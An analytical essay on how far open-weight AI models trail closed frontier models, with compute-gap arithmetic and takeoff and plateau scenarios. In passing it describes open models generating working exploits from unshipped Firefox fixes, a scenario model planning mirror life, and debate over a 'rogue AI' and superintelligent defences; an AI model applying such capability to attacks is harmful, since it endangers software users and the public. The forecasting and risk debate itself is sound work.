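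Lambert also expects the closed labs to wait longer than they do now before offering their best models to other software companies, partly to prevent distillation. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, from April, he writes that the frontier is moving from code, which is plentiful online, to accounting, law and healthcare, where the useful data is private.

The lag in months hasn't grown so far, though this argument might suggest it would. Lambert's December estimate for Chinese models is close to Epoch AI's from May. But his argument is mainly about who will earn the most, and he expects its effects to become clear over five to ten years.

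### The case that followers keep catching up

Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match each era's first important closed model. In the first era, the open model Llama 3.1 matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, after about 17 months. Open models then took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model. In the current era of agents, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2. The team concludes that the time halves with each era, but six months is less than a third shorter than the 8.5 months for o1-preview.

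A plausible explanation is that a leading lab makes a discovery, and others work out what it did, copy it and learn from the new model's answers. Lambert reports that followers, often in China, also buy training environments at a steep discount after American labs have paid enormous sums for them.

But an open model can match the first closed model of an era and still trail the frontier. In the current era OpenAI and Anthropic have together released a model every 51 days on average, so in 4.8 months they would release two or three more. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with a closed model only 3.4 months older, when Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. Cloutier's team also picked the models and benchmarks for each era, and three eras are too few to establish a trend. Kimi K3 beats Fable 5 on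 the team's own combined score, but the team still prefers Fable for daily work.

Lambert's and SemiAnalysis's arguments are compatible, because followers could keep reproducing each advance within half a year while the leaders earned most of the money from the newest one.

### A constant lag and a growing gap

A lag in months can stay the same while the distance between the models grows. If effective compute multiplies by *g* each year and open developers are *L* years behind, the leader's advantage is

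*g*^*L*.

| Lag | Advantage at tenfold growth a year | Advantage at a hundredfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 100 times |

If growth speeds up from tenfold to a hundredfold a year and open models stay six months behind, the leader's advantage would rise from about threefold to tenfold. A chart of the lag in months would not show this increase. Open developers would have to halve their lag to three months to keep the advantage at about threefold.

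A model's capability doesn't grow in proportion to its effective compute. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, tripling effective compute lowers the part of the loss above the floor by about 18%, and increasing it tenfold lowers that part by a third, which is a substantial difference between two models.

A lag of the same number of months may already represent more progress than it used to. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, and at that speed six months bring as much progress as eleven once did. Mowshowitz thought Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier open models, but added that "the months are denser now".

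### If progress stays steady

If progress stayed steady, an open superintelligent model would probably arrive. At today's lag, it would come four to eight months after the first closed release, and perhaps eight to twelve months after a lab began using such a model internally. Someone would still have to pay for it and choose to publish it, and governments would have to allow its publication.

A delay of less than a year would matter little to most users, such as a company automating its accounts, but it would matter more for security. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get models with similar abilities and no safeguards.

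Mythos and GLM-5.3 were a first test of how useful that time is. In October Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos's weights had become public in April, because GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little visible harm. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures he became less sure, and wrote that "fine" understated the disruption for anyone who hadn't expected a turbulent period. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks for roughly $1,000 each from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but users hadn't yet received.

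The lack of a disaster is somewhat reassuring, but Lambert's argument compares a real release with an imagined one. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, companies had already had months to fix flaws that Mythos had found. A superintelligent model could also create dangers that take longer to address than software flaws, and a six-month lag would then be too short.

### If one lab improves itself quickly

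A lab whose AI rapidly improved its own successors could leave open developers far behind within months. Suppose AI made algorithmic research ten times as fast but didn't affect the supply of chips. At Genewein and colleagues' growth rates, six months would bring five years of algorithmic progress, a 243-fold (3⁵) gain. Combined with six months of ordinary growth in physical compute, this would raise the lab's effective compute about 470-fold, compared with just over threefold at the normal pace.

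Open developers might also fall more than six months behind. The leader would have good reasons to keep its model and methods secret, which would leave open developers with nothing to distil and little to copy. They could start a similar loop later with their own models, and would catch up if the leader's loop soon ran into diminishing returns. Otherwise, open superintelligence might arrive years after the leader's, or never if the leader or a government prevented it.

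*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a rapid takeoff of this kind at a fictional American lab, with a Chinese rival close behind. In *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t …*, Andrew Dickson criticised the scenario for leaving out open models, noting that it uses the term "open source" only once, in passing. He argued that even if open models were a year behind, far more people would have them, including some who would remove every safeguard. In the scenario, a model from early 2028 can plan the creation of mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules that could destroy the biosphere. If open models lagged by a year, almost anyone could have that ability by early 2029.

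Kokotajlo replied that he and his co-authors had little space and hadn't thought much about open models. He wrote that a minor lab might publish the equivalent of a February 2027 model in 2028, but that by then many superintelligences would be at work in the economy and the military. They would probably detect a terrorist group before it could use a bioweapon, and would know how to limit the damage if it succeeded. He wrote that during an intelligence explosion, a year is "so long that it means irrelevance". He said he wasn't confident, and invited Dickson to write an alternative scenario.

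For the years before the takeoff, Kokotajlo gave a different reason. He expected open models to be too weak to make a dangerous virus on their own, and he expected few groups to want one. He would worry much more if someone could show that ten groups wanted to make such a virus and lacked only the expertise that AI could provide.

Dickson asked why a rogue AI that was terrifying in 2028 should be harmless a year later. Kokotajlo's answer works only if the more advanced systems are under control and people use them to protect everyone. It also depends on a fast takeoff, as he acknowledged. In a slower one, dangerous open models could spread before anyone had superintelligent defences, so Dickson's criticism is strongest for slow and moderate takeoffs. In a very fast takeoff, open models would arrive too late to have almost any effect on who holds power, but they could still do serious harm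 before the defences were ready.

### If progress reaches a plateau

Open models would have the best chance of catching up if frontier models stopped improving. Something similar happened after GPT-4, when OpenAI concentrated on making its standard models cheaper and faster. On Cloutier and colleagues' scale, the open model DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024, almost level with GPT-4o at 95.5. By then OpenAI had pulled ahead again with o1-preview.

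If capabilities plateaued below superintelligence, neither open nor closed models would reach it. If they plateaued just above it, open models would probably reach superintelligence within a year or two of closed ones, as methods spread and falling costs let more developers afford the necessary training. The delay would then matter only if the first lab had used its head start to gain a lasting advantage, such as control of the chip supply.

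A deliberate pause by the leading labs would also narrow the gap if followers carried on. If every leading lab matched Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, a six-month lag would shrink by about a quarter. Dickson warned that a slowdown could increase the danger from open models, because people would face them for longer without help from more advanced AI. Labs would also have more time to make their own models safe, so a pause that didn't cover open developers would reduce the risk from the labs' models but increase the risk from open ones.
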